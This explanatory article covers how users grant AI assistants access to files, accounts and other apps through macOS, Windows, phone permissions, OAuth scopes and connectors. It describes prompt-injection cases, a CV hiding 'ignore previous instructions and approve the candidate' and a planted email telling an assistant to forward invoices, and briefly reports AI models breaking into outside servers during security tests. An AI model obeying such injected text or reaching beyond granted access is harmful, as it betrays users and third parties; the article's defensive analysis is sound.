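# Consent and user control over which apps and data an AI assistant can access

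## What an AI assistant can reach and what consent to it means

An AI assistant is software built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) that answers requests using a person's own data, such as mail, messages, files and calendars. An assistant that also takes steps on its own, such as sending a message or changing a file, is usually called an agent. A *grant* is any decision by a user that lets an assistant reach some data or function, whether the user makes it in a phone's settings, on a mail provider's sign-in page or in the assistant's own window. Choosing which grants to make is the main way users keep an assistant out of data they would rather not share, and it also determines how useful the assistant can be.

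A user might ask an AI assistant to find a dentist appointment in their mail and put it in their calendar. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of an assistant that could do this: a language model, a standing text that defines what the assistant does, a memory that keeps past exchanges and user data, and a set of tools, which are functions such as "search the mailbox" or "create a calendar entry". The model cannot open a mailbox by itself. It produces text that names a tool and the values to pass to it, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

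The request doesn't include a dentist's name, a sender or a date, so the assistant first has to search every message. Suppose the search returns four: a reminder for next Tuesday, a confirmation of an earlier date that has since moved, an invoice, and a letter about a treatment plan. The assistant must open at least some of them to tell which appointment still stands. It then reads the person's calendars to check whether the appointment is already there and which calendar it belongs in, and writes a new entry with the time and address.

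The person wanted the assistant to use one message and create one calendar entry. The task required permission to read all the mail and to read and change the calendar, and the assistant may have read a bill and some medical details while doing it. Those details may also have left the device, since *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) points out that assistants that do not run locally send their input to the cloud for processing. If the entry is in a calendar shared with colleagues and its notes mention the treatment, the colleagues can now see that too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem particular to agents, which may carry information between contexts that a user would ordinarily keep separate. All of this can happen without an attack, with every step serving the request.

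### Routes to the data

The assistant could have found the appointment by other routes, for example by reading the reminder in a notification or on the screen. Zhou and Zhang (2026) write in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that different routes to the same goal may use different resources, and that permission for one doesn't necessarily cover another. Six routes matter in practice, and they overlap a good deal.

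*Files* are the most familiar kind of data and include documents, photos, downloads and the databases in which mail and message programs may keep local copies. *Accounts* hold data on a provider's servers, which an assistant can query over the internet without touching the user's device. *Notifications* contain small pieces of information from many apps, including message previews, delivery notices and sign-in codes. *Screen contents* reach the assistant as screenshots, which capture everything visible, whether or not it is relevant. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of assistants that use screenshots, conducted with blind computer users, lists screenshots, descriptions of the interface, commands, model outputs and interaction history among the records such assistants can leave behind.

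*Accessibility functions* open up more than their name suggests. Operating systems provide them so that people who cannot see a screen or use a mouse can still work with ordinary programs. *Tactile* (2026) describes how one program can use them to get a structured description of another program's window, including the role, name, current value, state and supported actions of each button or text field. The outside program can then trigger a button's action directly, without simulating a click on the screen. A screen reader uses these functions to read a window aloud, and an assistant can use them to read the open message in the mail program and then press "Save" in the calendar.

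*HIDAgent* (2026) explains that screen readers and assistants of this sort both need broad permissions because they have to interpret whatever program is running and send it commands. On Android phones, according to *Not an A11y* (2026), the screen description can include text from notifications, web pages, calendar entries, notes and contacts, as well as elements hidden from view. A user who grants accessibility access can therefore expose mail, messages and calendar to an assistant without granting access to each one separately.

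The last route is *stored memory*. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an assistant booking a flight takes the traveller's name and date of birth from memory and asks only for the credit card. Memory spares the user from repeating things, but it also lets data obtained under one grant of access turn up in a later task that never touches the original source. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) says such a memory may come to hold details of health, relationships, finances, location and daily routines, and it lists memories that users cannot inspect or delete as a separate risk.

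### Three layers at which a user may be asked

A *permission* is a grant that the operating system records and enforces, such as access to a folder, the microphone or the calendar. (Many authors use the word more broadly; Zhou and Zhang use it for any unit of policy that allows a specific operation.) *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how a phone app declares the permissions it wants in advance, and how the user must grant them before the app can use the feature or data. The user grants an *install-time permission* when installing the app and a *runtime permission* when the app first needs the data. In both cases the operating system checks which program is requesting access and to what, but not why, so an app allowed to read the calendar to book a dentist appointment can also read it for any other purpose.

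The account provider, such as the company that runs the user's mail, asks for consent separately. Most of these requests use *OAuth*, a standard that lets a user give one service access to an account at another without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The user signs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string of characters that represents limited access rights. A *scope* is a named bundle of these rights, such as "read all mail", and a token carries one or more scopes for a set time. Before OAuth, users commonly gave the outside service their password, which gave the service far more access than it needed. The only way to shut out one service was to change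 the password, which shut out all the others too.

The remaining layer is the assistant itself. A *connector* links the assistant to an outside app or account, usually using a scope that the account provider has issued. An *approval* is the user's yes or no to one action or tool call while the assistant is working, such as creating a calendar entry. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking language-model applications to outside data and tools. Its specification requires applications to obtain the user's explicit consent before they run any tool, but the protocol itself cannot enforce this, so enforcement falls to whoever builds the application. In the other two layers, the check normally sits outside the assistant. A connector with a single switch may also involve many parties. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the user, the application,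 one or more connector servers, one or more servers that issue tokens, and the databases or services behind them all.

Consent at one layer does not imply consent at the others. Letting an assistant use a phone's calendar does not give it a token for the user's mail account, or vice versa. Even with both, the assistant may stop for approval before it writes a calendar entry, depending on how its maker built it. Zhou and Zhang make a similar distinction within a single task, where access to a document need not include authority to transmit it.

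A refusal also covers only one route to the data. A user who declines the "read all mail" scope blocks access through the account, but the assistant can still reach the messages if the mail program keeps copies in a folder the assistant may open, or if the assistant has accessibility access and can read the mail window. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access-control system for agents, warns that this can also happen within a single layer, where removing one of two overlapping permissions may leave the access open through the other.

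Instructions in conversation are weaker still. Michael and Roesner use a distinction between "interaction-level" authorizations, which the user selects, and "system-level" authorizations, which take effect. A user who types "leave my work folder alone" has instructed the assistant but hasn't changed the operating system's permission for that folder.

### How much a grant covers, and for how long

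A *standing grant* lasts until the user withdraws it. Interfaces often offer one as "always allow", next to an option that covers only the current use. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of a user who chooses "Always Allow" for a mail-sending tool and so authorizes every future message, to any recipient and with any attachment.

The usual standard for how much access to grant is *least privilege*. In their 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. *Over-permissioning* means granting access that the task does not need, and *under-permissioning* means withholding access that it does need. For example, an assistant asked to find a dentist appointment in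 the user's mail and add it to the calendar has too much access if it can also send mail, and will fail if it cannot write to the calendar.

The rule is easier to apply to an app with a fixed job, such as a calculator or camera, because its designer can work out beforehand what it needs. An assistant gets a new job with every request, and Wu and colleagues describe two pressures towards excess access. First, a model can use only the tools and data it has been told about, so developers often give it unrestrained access to everything that might prove useful. Second, requests and tool descriptions are written in ordinary language, which can be imprecise. If a travel tool requires the "relevant" details of a passenger, the model has to infer which those are. Access can also exceed what the task needs because a provider offers no narrower grant, as when a mail provider's only option is "read all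 mail". Narrower grants, however, require more permission requests, which can lead to *prompt fatigue*, the tendency to approve frequent requests without reading them.

*Prompt injection* makes excess access more serious. In this attack, text hidden in content an assistant reads redirects what the assistant does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in the CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may follow it. The attack works because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one run of text and enforces no boundary between them.

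The mailbox in the dentist example is full of text written by other people. One message could contain invisible text that mentions a dentist, so that the search finds it, and tells the assistant to forward the month's invoices to a stranger. If the assistant has a scope for sending mail, the provider will accept the request because the token is valid and the scope covers it, even though the user never agreed to forward them. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools, so the permissions a user has granted roughly limit the possible harm.

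### Five tests of meaningful control

Older ideas of consent assume that what a person agrees to is fairly stable. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) gives the example of a patient, who agrees to a specific procedure with known risks, performed by identifiable practitioners within a set time. In contrast, a user may grant an assistant access months before a task, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a single instruction can lead to actions across several services. Valid consent at the outset is therefore not enough, and the user also needs some control over what happens afterward.

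*Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), on voice assistants, calls for consent that is voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on software that acts inside a person's online accounts, calls for authorization that is explicit, granular, task-specific and revocable, with logs the user can consult. Five tests cover most of the conditions in these two papers and in the legal definition of consent.

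1. *The user understands the grant.* For *Delegation Rights* that means knowing which software gets access, what data it exposes, how long access lasts, which actions it allows and which need separate confirmation. Complete understanding is too high a bar. Bromwich and Millum (2013), writing on consent in medical research, hold that consent can be valid even when the person does not understand everything that ought to be disclosed. The dentist's patient need not know what a token is, but does need to know that "read mail" means all of it. Attention counts as well: *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) makes full attention a condition of valid consent, and a hurried tap fails that condition however clear the wording.

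2. *The user could refuse it without losing everything.* Someone who keeps the assistant out of the mailbox should still be able to type in the date and have it put in the calendar. Wu and colleagues mention travellers who would rather enter their departure city by hand than have an agent infer it from the phone's location. If the only alternative to a grant is to give up the assistant altogether, the yes shows rather little about what the user wanted.

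3. *The user can limit it to the task.* Limits can run along several lines: which data, which actions, what period. *AC4A* gives the example of a grant that opens the calendar for July and no other month. What this test rules out is permission for one piece of work turning into a general licence to act inside the account.

4. *The user can see it being used.* A list of current grants shows what an assistant could do, which is different from what it did. *Delegation Rights* asks for a record of each action, its time, the authorization behind it and any extra confirmation. The idea is old. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a tamperproof record of when each file was last used, if it reached the owner, could help to expose unauthorized use. They also thought it hard to guarantee such discovery once someone had broken the security.

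5. *The user can withdraw it.* Withdrawal should cancel the assistant's credentials and stop pending work, and it should leave the user's underlying account intact. Timing is awkward: Saltzer and Schroeder noted that letting a program finish with a sensitive file may be unacceptable, while cutting it off at once may cause serious disruption. Copies are harder. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can outlive access to its source, so a user who disconnects the mailbox may still have the treatment plan sitting in the assistant's memory. Deleting it takes a separate step.

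A grant can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. A standing grant to read all mail may be well understood, easy to refuse, fully logged and simple to cancel, yet still give the assistant access to thousands of messages that have nothing to do with a dentist.

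## Permissions set by the operating system

A mail program often keeps copies of its messages in a folder on the user's computer, and an assistant looking for a dentist appointment could search that folder without contacting the mail provider. Like any program, the assistant has to open the folder through the operating system, which identifies the program making the request and checks for a stored decision about that program and that folder. If there is one, the system applies it. If not, it usually prompts the user, stores the answer and applies it from then on. For some resources, it refuses access without a prompt, and the user has to allow access in the settings.

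### How macOS checks a request

On a Mac, a component called Transparency, Consent and Control (*TCC*) manages these permissions. *Permissions, privacy and TCC*, an article on the Eclectic Light Company's website about macOS, dates TCC's current form to 2018 and distinguishes it from older controls. Those controls use each file's attributes to determine which user accounts may read or change it, whatever program they use. TCC sets access for each program separately, so a photo editor may have access to the Documents folder while a chat assistant on the same Mac does not. In macOS 26, TCC protected the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, cloud storage, removable and network drives, and Time Machine backups, among other things.

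A user can give an app access to files by consent, which means approving a prompt, or by intent, which means choosing a file in the system's own "open" or "save" window. macOS treats that choice as permission for that file. It shows no prompt and, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) explains, doesn't change the app's privacy settings. If a user chooses a letter from their dentist this way, the assistant gets access to only that letter. However, the user has to find the letter themselves, so this method doesn't help if they wanted the assistant to find it.

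TCC also has a rule for programs started by other programs. A command typed into Terminal, the Mac's text-command app, has no privacy settings of its own, so TCC traces back through the programs that led to it until it finds an app that does, normally Terminal. Helper programs likewise count as part of their parent app. This matters for assistants because many agents for programmers run as Terminal commands. If a user once gave Terminal broad access so that a backup script would work, an agent started from Terminal today would get the same access without a prompt naming the agent, and the settings would list only Terminal.

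macOS 27 (Golden Gate), released in 2026, changed the check in two ways. Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* describes the first. When an app tried to read files belonging to another developer's app, macOS used to ask the user. Now it refuses by default, and the user can allow access only in the Privacy & Security settings. To the app, the file may simply appear to be missing. The new default protects people who would have approved the prompt in a hurry, but it also means that users don't learn there was a decision to make.

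In the second change, Apple moved the database that stores the user's permission choices to a protected location, according to a developer quoted by Tsai in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, so an attacker with access to the whole disk could no longer edit the user's privacy settings. Before that, an attacker could have used this one broad permission to grant others.

### Full Disk Access

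*Full Disk Access* is a very broad permission. It exists because a backup program has to copy everything, and a backup would be of little use if it skipped every folder the user forgot to approve. The user cannot grant it through an ordinary prompt and, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, must add the app explicitly in the system settings.

An app with Full Disk Access can reach messages, emails, photos, videos and the data of other user accounts on the same Mac. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* adds that the app can read, change, delete and export all this without asking again. File attributes still limit this access somewhat, but they do little to keep an assistant out of its own user's data.

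An assistant's maker has an obvious reason to ask for Full Disk Access. Before version 27.3, the ordinary folder prompts did not cover the folder where Apple's Mail program stores its messages, so a user who wanted an assistant to search those files had to open nearly everything else as well. Granting Full Disk Access is also usually the simplest remedy when an app has trouble with protected folders, according to The Eclectic Light Company, which warns that this can leave many apps with access they don't need.

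On 2 October 2026, after incidents involving Meta's agent Muse, Apple published a notice to developers announcing stricter controls. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that Apple objected that certain apps used the permission in ways that put people's documents, mail, messages and browsing history at risk, often without their realising it. Apple expected more capable agents to make this worse. It also noted that access to a communication app affects the people at the other end of the conversation, who never see a prompt. In the notice, Apple gave no date for the new controls and did not describe them beyond saying that granting the permission would take "very explicit user action".

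Pogorelec discusses the notice alongside several cases from the summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems, mostly during security tests. Those cases are weak evidence about Full Disk Access because the models broke into servers over a network, which a stricter dialog on a Mac would not have prevented.

In *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, Voorhees (2026) immediately objected to the notice, calling Apple's description of Full Disk Access as something for backup apps "nonsense". Only a handful of the apps with the permission on Voorhees's MacBook Pro were backup apps. The others included launchers, a text-selection tool, a news reader, the file organiser Hazel, Apple's own Pixelmator Pro and TestFlight, and an American football game. Voorhees accepted that agents pose a real risk but feared that Apple would restrict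 which kinds of app could have the permission.

The list shows that a rule written for backup software would affect many ordinary programs. It is weaker evidence that those programs need the whole disk, since a football game, for example, has no obvious need for it. Apple acknowledges on its support page that file indexers, disk cleaners and security apps may also ask for broad access, and adds that some apps ask for it without needing it. Both sides could be right, because a launcher that searches files may need only five folders, and until 27.3 Apple gave it no good way to get access to just those.

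### The dialog in macOS 27.3

Apple released the second test version of macOS 27.3 to developers on 16 November 2026, with the new controls in it. Nobody lost the permission, but the way to it became much longer. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, and Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, describe the steps:

1. The user opens the Full Disk Access list in the settings, clicks a plus sign and locates the app on the disk. Earlier versions usually listed the app already, next to a switch, and let the user drag its icon into the list. Tsai found that neither worked any more.
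2. A dialog warns that the Mac will no longer be able to keep the user's data "private and secure" if the app bypasses the system's protections. The default button is "Choose Folders", which leads to a grant for particular folders only. The other choices are to cancel or to click "Bypass System Protections".
3. A user who chooses to bypass gets a second screen with three separate statements about what the app could reach, each with its own red "OK" button. They cover messages, emails and photos, and the possibility that the app could "browse as you", including on bank and medical sites.
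4. After the third "OK", the button "Turn On Full Disk Access" becomes active. The user clicks it, enters a password and confirms once more.
5. From then on, the app's entry under "Files & Folders" carries an exclamation mark and a red stop sign.

Viticci (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* that, as another reminder, the menu bar always shows a list of the apps that have Full Disk Access.

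This is a clear improvement on two of the five tests of meaningful control. The user can now limit the grant, and a quick press of the return key would normally select the narrower choice. The marks in the settings and the menu bar also make the grant harder to forget, although they show only that an app has access, not what it has read.

It is harder to judge whether people understand the grant any better. The second screen says in plain words what is at stake, unlike the old switch. But people can come to click three "OK" buttons as automatically as one, and Viticci expects experienced users to "happily click through Apple's new scare sheets" to give agents such as Codex and Claude the whole disk. Heer thinks the screen makes the requesting app look like malware, which could frighten people away from a backup program they ought to have. These reactions all came within a day or so of the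 release from people who write about Macs or develop software for them professionally, so they don't measure what an ordinary user understands from the dialog.

The new steps apply only to new requests, and Apple told developers that all permissions users had already granted would remain in effect. People therefore don't have to re-approve a backup program that has worked for years. But the steps also don't apply to the users the October notice was about, who had already given an agent access to their disks without realising how much that covered. Only the marks in the settings or the menu bar may prompt them to reconsider.

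Some new installations also avoid the longer procedure. Makers of backup software can apply for an *entitlement*, a right that Apple approves and the developer builds into the app's signature. It restores the older, simpler way of granting access. Known apps can still use the older way for now without an entitlement, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*. Apple therefore decides which companies' requests appear with three red buttons. Tsai could not tell from Apple's description whether the entitlement only removes the warnings or some functions will stop working without it.

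### Control over other apps

An assistant that cannot open the mail folder may still be able to operate the mail program. Version 27.2 of macOS controlled this kind of access with a single switch, "Device Control and Data Access", which did not distinguish between a screen reader and an AI assistant. According to Apple's description, quoted by Hackett (2026) in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, an app with this permission could view and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, track websites, record the screen and control any other app.

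The second beta of 27.3 splits the switch in two. "Accessibility" is now for assistive technology such as screen readers and voice control, whose makers can apply for an entitlement. All other software that controls other programs falls under "System & App Protection Override". The user can name the apps that the assistant may control, for example Mail but not Messages, and can also require it to ask each time. If the user instead lets the assistant bypass the protections without naming apps, it can control the whole Mac, see every window, including those in the background, and record every keystroke.

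Leaving the mail folder off the list of folders achieves little if the assistant is also allowed to control Mail. Letting it control Mail is at least a visible choice with a recognisable name, which "Device Control and Data Access" was not.

An indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another. Pogorelec found that early testers on Reddit discussed this indicator most, and several complained that they could not dismiss it. One called it "super annoying", particularly for window managers, which constantly rearrange windows with the user's approval. Viticci mentions a Terminal command that apparently turns it off. The complaint is fair, since people soon ignore a warning that is always displayed. But an indicator that any user could permanently hide would not help someone who granted control by mistake.

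### What developers objected to, and what Apple changed

Tsai, who develops Mac software, had a more basic objection to the second beta. An app could not specify to macOS which folders it needed or check which ones the user had chosen. The developer therefore had to write instructions, and the user had to follow them through the settings folder by folder. Apple advised users who were unsure which folders to pick to contact the developer. The narrow grant, which Apple wanted people to choose, was therefore harder to use than the broad one in an important respect, because the user had to know where the app's data was, and few people know which folder holds their text messages.

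Kevin Grant, a developer whom Tsai quotes, doubted that apps would handle every combination of allowed and refused folders, or that users would understand what each combination implied. He preferred that the app propose the combinations it could work with, ideally just one, in words the user could follow. Users would then get fewer and better questions, but the app's maker would make the initial judgment about how much access is reasonable.

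Tsai also wanted a read-only option. In both betas, an app with permission to read a folder can also change and delete its contents. An assistant needs only to read for many jobs, such as finding the dentist's reminder. Read-only access would prevent accidental changes and deletions, but it would not stop an assistant from sending what it reads to a server. Tsai deals with that risk separately, by blocking most apps from the network.

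The settings also may not work. Tsai still hears from customers whose apps request a permission but never appear in the list, or who find that macOS still blocks an app after they have granted it access. Fixing this can require an undocumented command or, in bad cases, a restart in recovery mode with system protections off, after which the user has to grant every permission to every app again. Users who go through that probably won't consider each permission carefully the second time.

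Apple's third beta, released at the end of November, partly addressed the first objection with a feature called "Private Folders", which a user of the social network X noticed on 3 December. Neto (2026) explains in *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* that when an app tries to enter a protected folder, such as the one for Mail or Messages, a window shows the number of emails or messages in that folder and the date of the oldest, with a reminder that the app will also have access to future messages. Network drives and removable drives have their own prompts.

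Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, says the feature lets apps request particular sensitive folders. If so, the user no longer has to know where the messages are, which resolves much of Tsai's first complaint. The complaint about read-only access still applies because, according to Neto, the app can still read, delete, change and export anything in the folder.

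The message count is perhaps the best of the changes. A user thinking of one appointment may read "Access to Mail" and picture one message. A count in the tens of thousands, shown beside a date from fifteen years ago, corrects that picture as the user is deciding. However, the count doesn't show what the assistant will do with the messages, and a large number may look normal to someone who sees one like it in every such prompt.

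Apple had not released version 27.3 to the public by 7 December 2026, when it gave developers a release candidate. MacRumors explains in *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026) that this becomes the public version if no further bugs turn up. Until the public release, most Mac users still had the single device-control switch and the older, shorter process for granting Full Disk Access.

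### Windows 11

Windows started out more open, because an ordinary desktop program runs with the rights of the person who started it and can normally open that person's documents without a prompt. So when Microsoft announced in late 2025 that agents would work inside Windows 11, many users assumed the agents would be able to look through everything. Windows Report's *Windows 11 AI File Access Triggers Backlash, Microsoft Adds Consent Prompts* describes public anger at messaging that many found vague and misleading, and privacy advocates' fears that agents would quietly scan files.

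By default, an AI agent in Windows has no access to the six folders where most people keep their personal files: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos. When an agent needs these folders, Windows asks the user, who can allow access once, allow it always or refuse. In the settings, the user can choose always, ask every time or never for each agent, giving Copilot access to the folders while denying it to another agent, for example. Turning on the experimental agent features does not by itself give agents access to any of the folders.

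The decision covers all six folders together, so a user who wants an agent to sort the Downloads folder must also give it access to Documents and Pictures. However clear the prompt is, this grants more access than the task requires. Apple's design offers finer-grained control here, but Windows does more to distinguish agents from other software by giving them their own permissions. macOS treats an agent as another app, or as part of Terminal.

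The scheme also has a gap that stems from Windows' original approach to permissions. It governs only agents that run through Microsoft's new framework. An assistant that a user installs as an ordinary desktop program has the same access as any other desktop program, and Windows may never show the six-folder prompt.

### Phones

Phones separated apps much more strictly from the start. On iOS and Android, each app keeps its data in a private area that other apps cannot open, and a third-party assistant has to ask for access to anything beyond its own data.

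On an iPhone, an assistant can ask for access to contacts, calendars, photos, the microphone and location, each with a prompt at the time of use. The user can limit several of these permissions, for example by sharing only selected photos or contacts, or by letting an app add calendar entries without reading existing ones. The iPhone has no equivalent of the Mac's Full Disk Access permission. A third-party assistant cannot open messages stored by the Mail or Messages app, read another app's window or press its buttons, even if the user wants it to. To read mail, it generally needs access to the user's online account, or a screenshot or file that the user provides.

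Android has similar prompts for contacts, calendars, photos and text messages, although Google's app store rules limit which apps may request access to messages. It also has several much broader permissions that the user must turn on in the settings. One lets an app read every notification, and another lets it access the phone's shared storage, but not the private areas of other apps. The accessibility permission is the broadest because it gives the assistant access even to a mail app whose files it cannot read. A user can also make a rival product the phone's default assistant, which can then receive the text and an image of the current screen when the user opens it.

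The iPhone's limits apply even to users who would approve anything, which protects people who don't read prompts. They also prevent users who understand the risk from letting an assistant handle their messages. Android leaves that choice to the user, but only through the accessibility permission, which is crude. The Mac long resembled Android in this respect. Version 27.3, which has separate permissions for folders, for control of named apps and for assistive technology, is an attempt to offer something in between.

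### The maker's own assistant

All these prompts apply to software from outside the operating system, whereas Siri AI, Apple's own assistant, is part of it. Viticci relays the argument that Apple benefits from discouraging users from giving Full Disk Access to other companies' agents, when Siri AI has comparable access on a Mac without going through the same procedure or appearing in the Full Disk Access list. Viticci is "somewhat sympathetic" to this argument.

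Apple does not exempt everything it makes, since Pixelmator Pro and TestFlight appear on Voorhees's list. There is also a reasonable case for treating built-in components differently, because Apple wrote the system that enforces the permissions. A Mac user already has to trust Apple's code with the disk, and a prompt could not keep a dishonest Apple out. With Meta or OpenAI, the prompt marks the point at which another company gets access.

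However, this reason covers only part of what a permission prompt is for. A user may trust Apple entirely and still not want an assistant to read their medical letters while it looks for an appointment. Trust in the maker also does not help against prompt injection, which can mislead any company's model. On both points, the user has as much reason to limit Siri AI as a rival, and would benefit from the same choice of folders and the same mark in the settings. Viticci's account shows only that Siri AI is absent from this procedure and this list. Other switches may restrict it, but the Full Disk Access list does not show users every assistant that can read the disk.

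The permissions could help or hurt Apple's rivals. Apple has a clear advantage because users of rival assistants have to get past the red buttons, while Siri AI's users don't. But Viticci suggests that people who distrust Meta or OpenAI may be more willing to try their agents if they can limit access to a folder or two, provided the companies make their products work with partial access.

An operating system's maker can put its own assistant through the same procedure, as Microsoft does. Windows Report names Copilot, Researcher and Analyst, all Microsoft products, as agents subject to the new prompt. Oddly, this means Copilot may have to ask for access to the Documents folder while a competitor's ordinary desktop program does not.

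On Android, Google's Gemini can receive the contents of the screen when called, and so can a rival assistant that the user has made the default. But Android also reserves certain permissions for software that the phone's manufacturer has signed or built in, and the manufacturer can grant some ordinary permissions to such software in advance, so that the user never sees a prompt for them. A preinstalled Gemini is eligible for this treatment, unlike an assistant downloaded from the app store. How much of Gemini's access depends on such grants varies by phone and feature, so users cannot easily work out from the settings how much its prompts differ from a rival's.

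## Account scopes, connectors and approvals inside the assistant

An assistant that cannot open the mail folder on someone's computer can still request the same messages from the provider's server. The provider, not the operating system, then checks a token to decide whether to grant the request. The user may have approved that token in a browser months before the task came up.

### How an account grant works

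When someone connects an assistant to Gmail through OAuth, the grant goes through these steps:

1. The user clicks "Connect", and the assistant's software opens a Google page in the browser. It passes along its own identifier, the scopes it wants and the address for Google's reply.
2. The user signs in to Google, which shows a consent screen with the assistant's name and a short description of each scope.
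3. If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the assistant's software with a temporary code.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token.
5. It attaches the token to every request. Gmail's server checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request, then carries out the request or refuses it.
6. The token expires, often after about an hour, or the user revokes the grant before then.

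The access token's expiry rarely limits how long the assistant keeps its access. Composio's *Is it safe to connect Claude to Gmail?*, a guide from a company that sells such integrations, explains that Google also issues a longer-lived *refresh token*, which the software uses to get a new access token without asking the user to log in again. The grant can last for years, though the short life of each access token limits the damage if someone steals one.

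### One message out of 20,000

Suppose the mailbox in the dentist example holds 20,000 messages, and the assistant needs one of them, the reminder for next Tuesday's appointment. Google lists fourteen scopes for Gmail. The usual choice for reading is `gmail.readonly`, described as "View your email messages and settings", which gives the assistant access to all 20,000 messages. To add the appointment, the assistant also needs a calendar scope such as `calendar.events`, which lets it view and change events on all the user's calendars.

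Narrower scopes tend to fail this task. With `gmail.metadata`, the assistant can read labels and headers, such as the sender and subject, but not the message text. Gmail's search doesn't work under this scope, so the assistant would have to go through the headers of the whole mailbox. If the subject line is only "Appointment reminder", the assistant would find the right message but not the appointment time.

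Another scope, `gmail.addons.current.message.readonly`, lets an add-on inside Gmail read only the message the user has open, and only while the add-on is running. This limit is close to ideal, but the user has to find the message first, just as they have to find a file in the Mac's "open" window.

Calendar access involves a similar trade-off. With `calendar.app.created`, an app can create a separate calendar and change events only there. The user would see the appointment on their screen, but the assistant couldn't check whether they had already entered it elsewhere.

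None of the fourteen Gmail scopes limits access by sender, date or subject. Such a scope would help little here, because the user named no sender or date. Google could run the search itself and ask the user which results to share with the assistant, but no Gmail scope works that way.

Google vets companies that request access to Gmail data. It classes `gmail.send` as "sensitive" and `gmail.readonly` as "restricted", its strictest category, so it treats reading a whole mailbox as a bigger risk than sending mail in the user's name. A company that stores restricted data on its servers must go through a security assessment. The assessment may improve how the company protects the messages, but it doesn't limit how many messages the company can access.

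The assistant's maker also chooses which scopes to request, and may request more than the job needs. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a thread on the forum for n8n, a tool for automating work across apps, a developer wanted only to send mail and manage a calendar. They found that Google had also detected requests for permission to read and modify mail, and even for full access. In another thread, *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user reports that the connection failed unless they accepted every permission. Others advised setting up a custom credential with only the read scope, which is too difficult for most private users. Two forum threads can't show how common the problem is.

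Another way to limit the data an assistant can access is to connect an account that holds only what it needs. For a Google connector that a whole team shares, Anthropic tells administrators that "there are no scopes to choose" and recommends a dedicated Google account. The account starts out empty, and the company shares with it only the folders and calendars that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, needs. A private user could similarly have Gmail forward the dentist's messages to a second account and connect only that one. This works well for someone who knows in advance which messages will matter.

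### Connectors in four companies' products

Private users set up a connector mostly by going through the OAuth steps. (OpenAI calls its connectors "apps", and Google calls them "Connected Apps".) The products differ in how much a single switch covers. Claude has separate connectors for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains how to turn each one on or off from the chat window. Copilot also has switches for each conversation.

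Google's Gemini has one Workspace connection for mail, documents, files, calendar, notes and tasks. In one of Google's examples, a user asks Gemini to check a friend's email about a trip and add the trip to the calendar, much like the dentist task. The single connection makes this easy, but it doesn't suit someone who wants Gemini to manage their calendar without reading their mail.

Private users normally have to connect an outside account before ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot can reach it. Microsoft (2025) described connectors in Copilot for Windows as opt-in when it introduced them. Gemini is different because Google already holds the user's mail. According to Google, some Connected Apps work with Gemini automatically, though users can disconnect them. Personal Intelligence, which draws on connected apps to personalise answers, is on by default in each new chat, and Google notes that turning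 it off applies only to the current chat.

At work, an administrator makes the first decision, and the defaults vary. Anthropic keeps connectors off until an owner of the company's account enables them. Google (2025) turned on Gemini's access to Workspace apps by default when it made the feature generally available to organisations. The "federated" connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, fetch data live from outside services and are also on by default. According to Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview*, administrators have seven days to review each new connector before employees can use it, and can disable it or limit it to certain groups. Topedia's *How to disable all Federated Copilot Connectors by default* (2026) favours switching them all off first and enabling them only for a particular group or trial.

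Turning on an app for an organisation usually only allows employees to connect it. OpenAI says that for most apps in ChatGPT, each person still has to sign in to their own account, and Microsoft's federated connectors also require this. Anthropic offers an exception called auto-connect, in which an owner authorizes a connector once for the whole organisation and employees get access when they first log in. The employer consents on behalf of employees, who may never see a consent screen themselves.

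Whether reading and writing are separate choices depends on the product and on who is choosing. Microsoft's federated connectors can only read, so Copilot could use one to find the dentist appointment in a Google Calendar but not to add it. In Claude, owners can set each tool or category of tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". They could let Claude search mail but block it from sending any, and employees cannot override the block.

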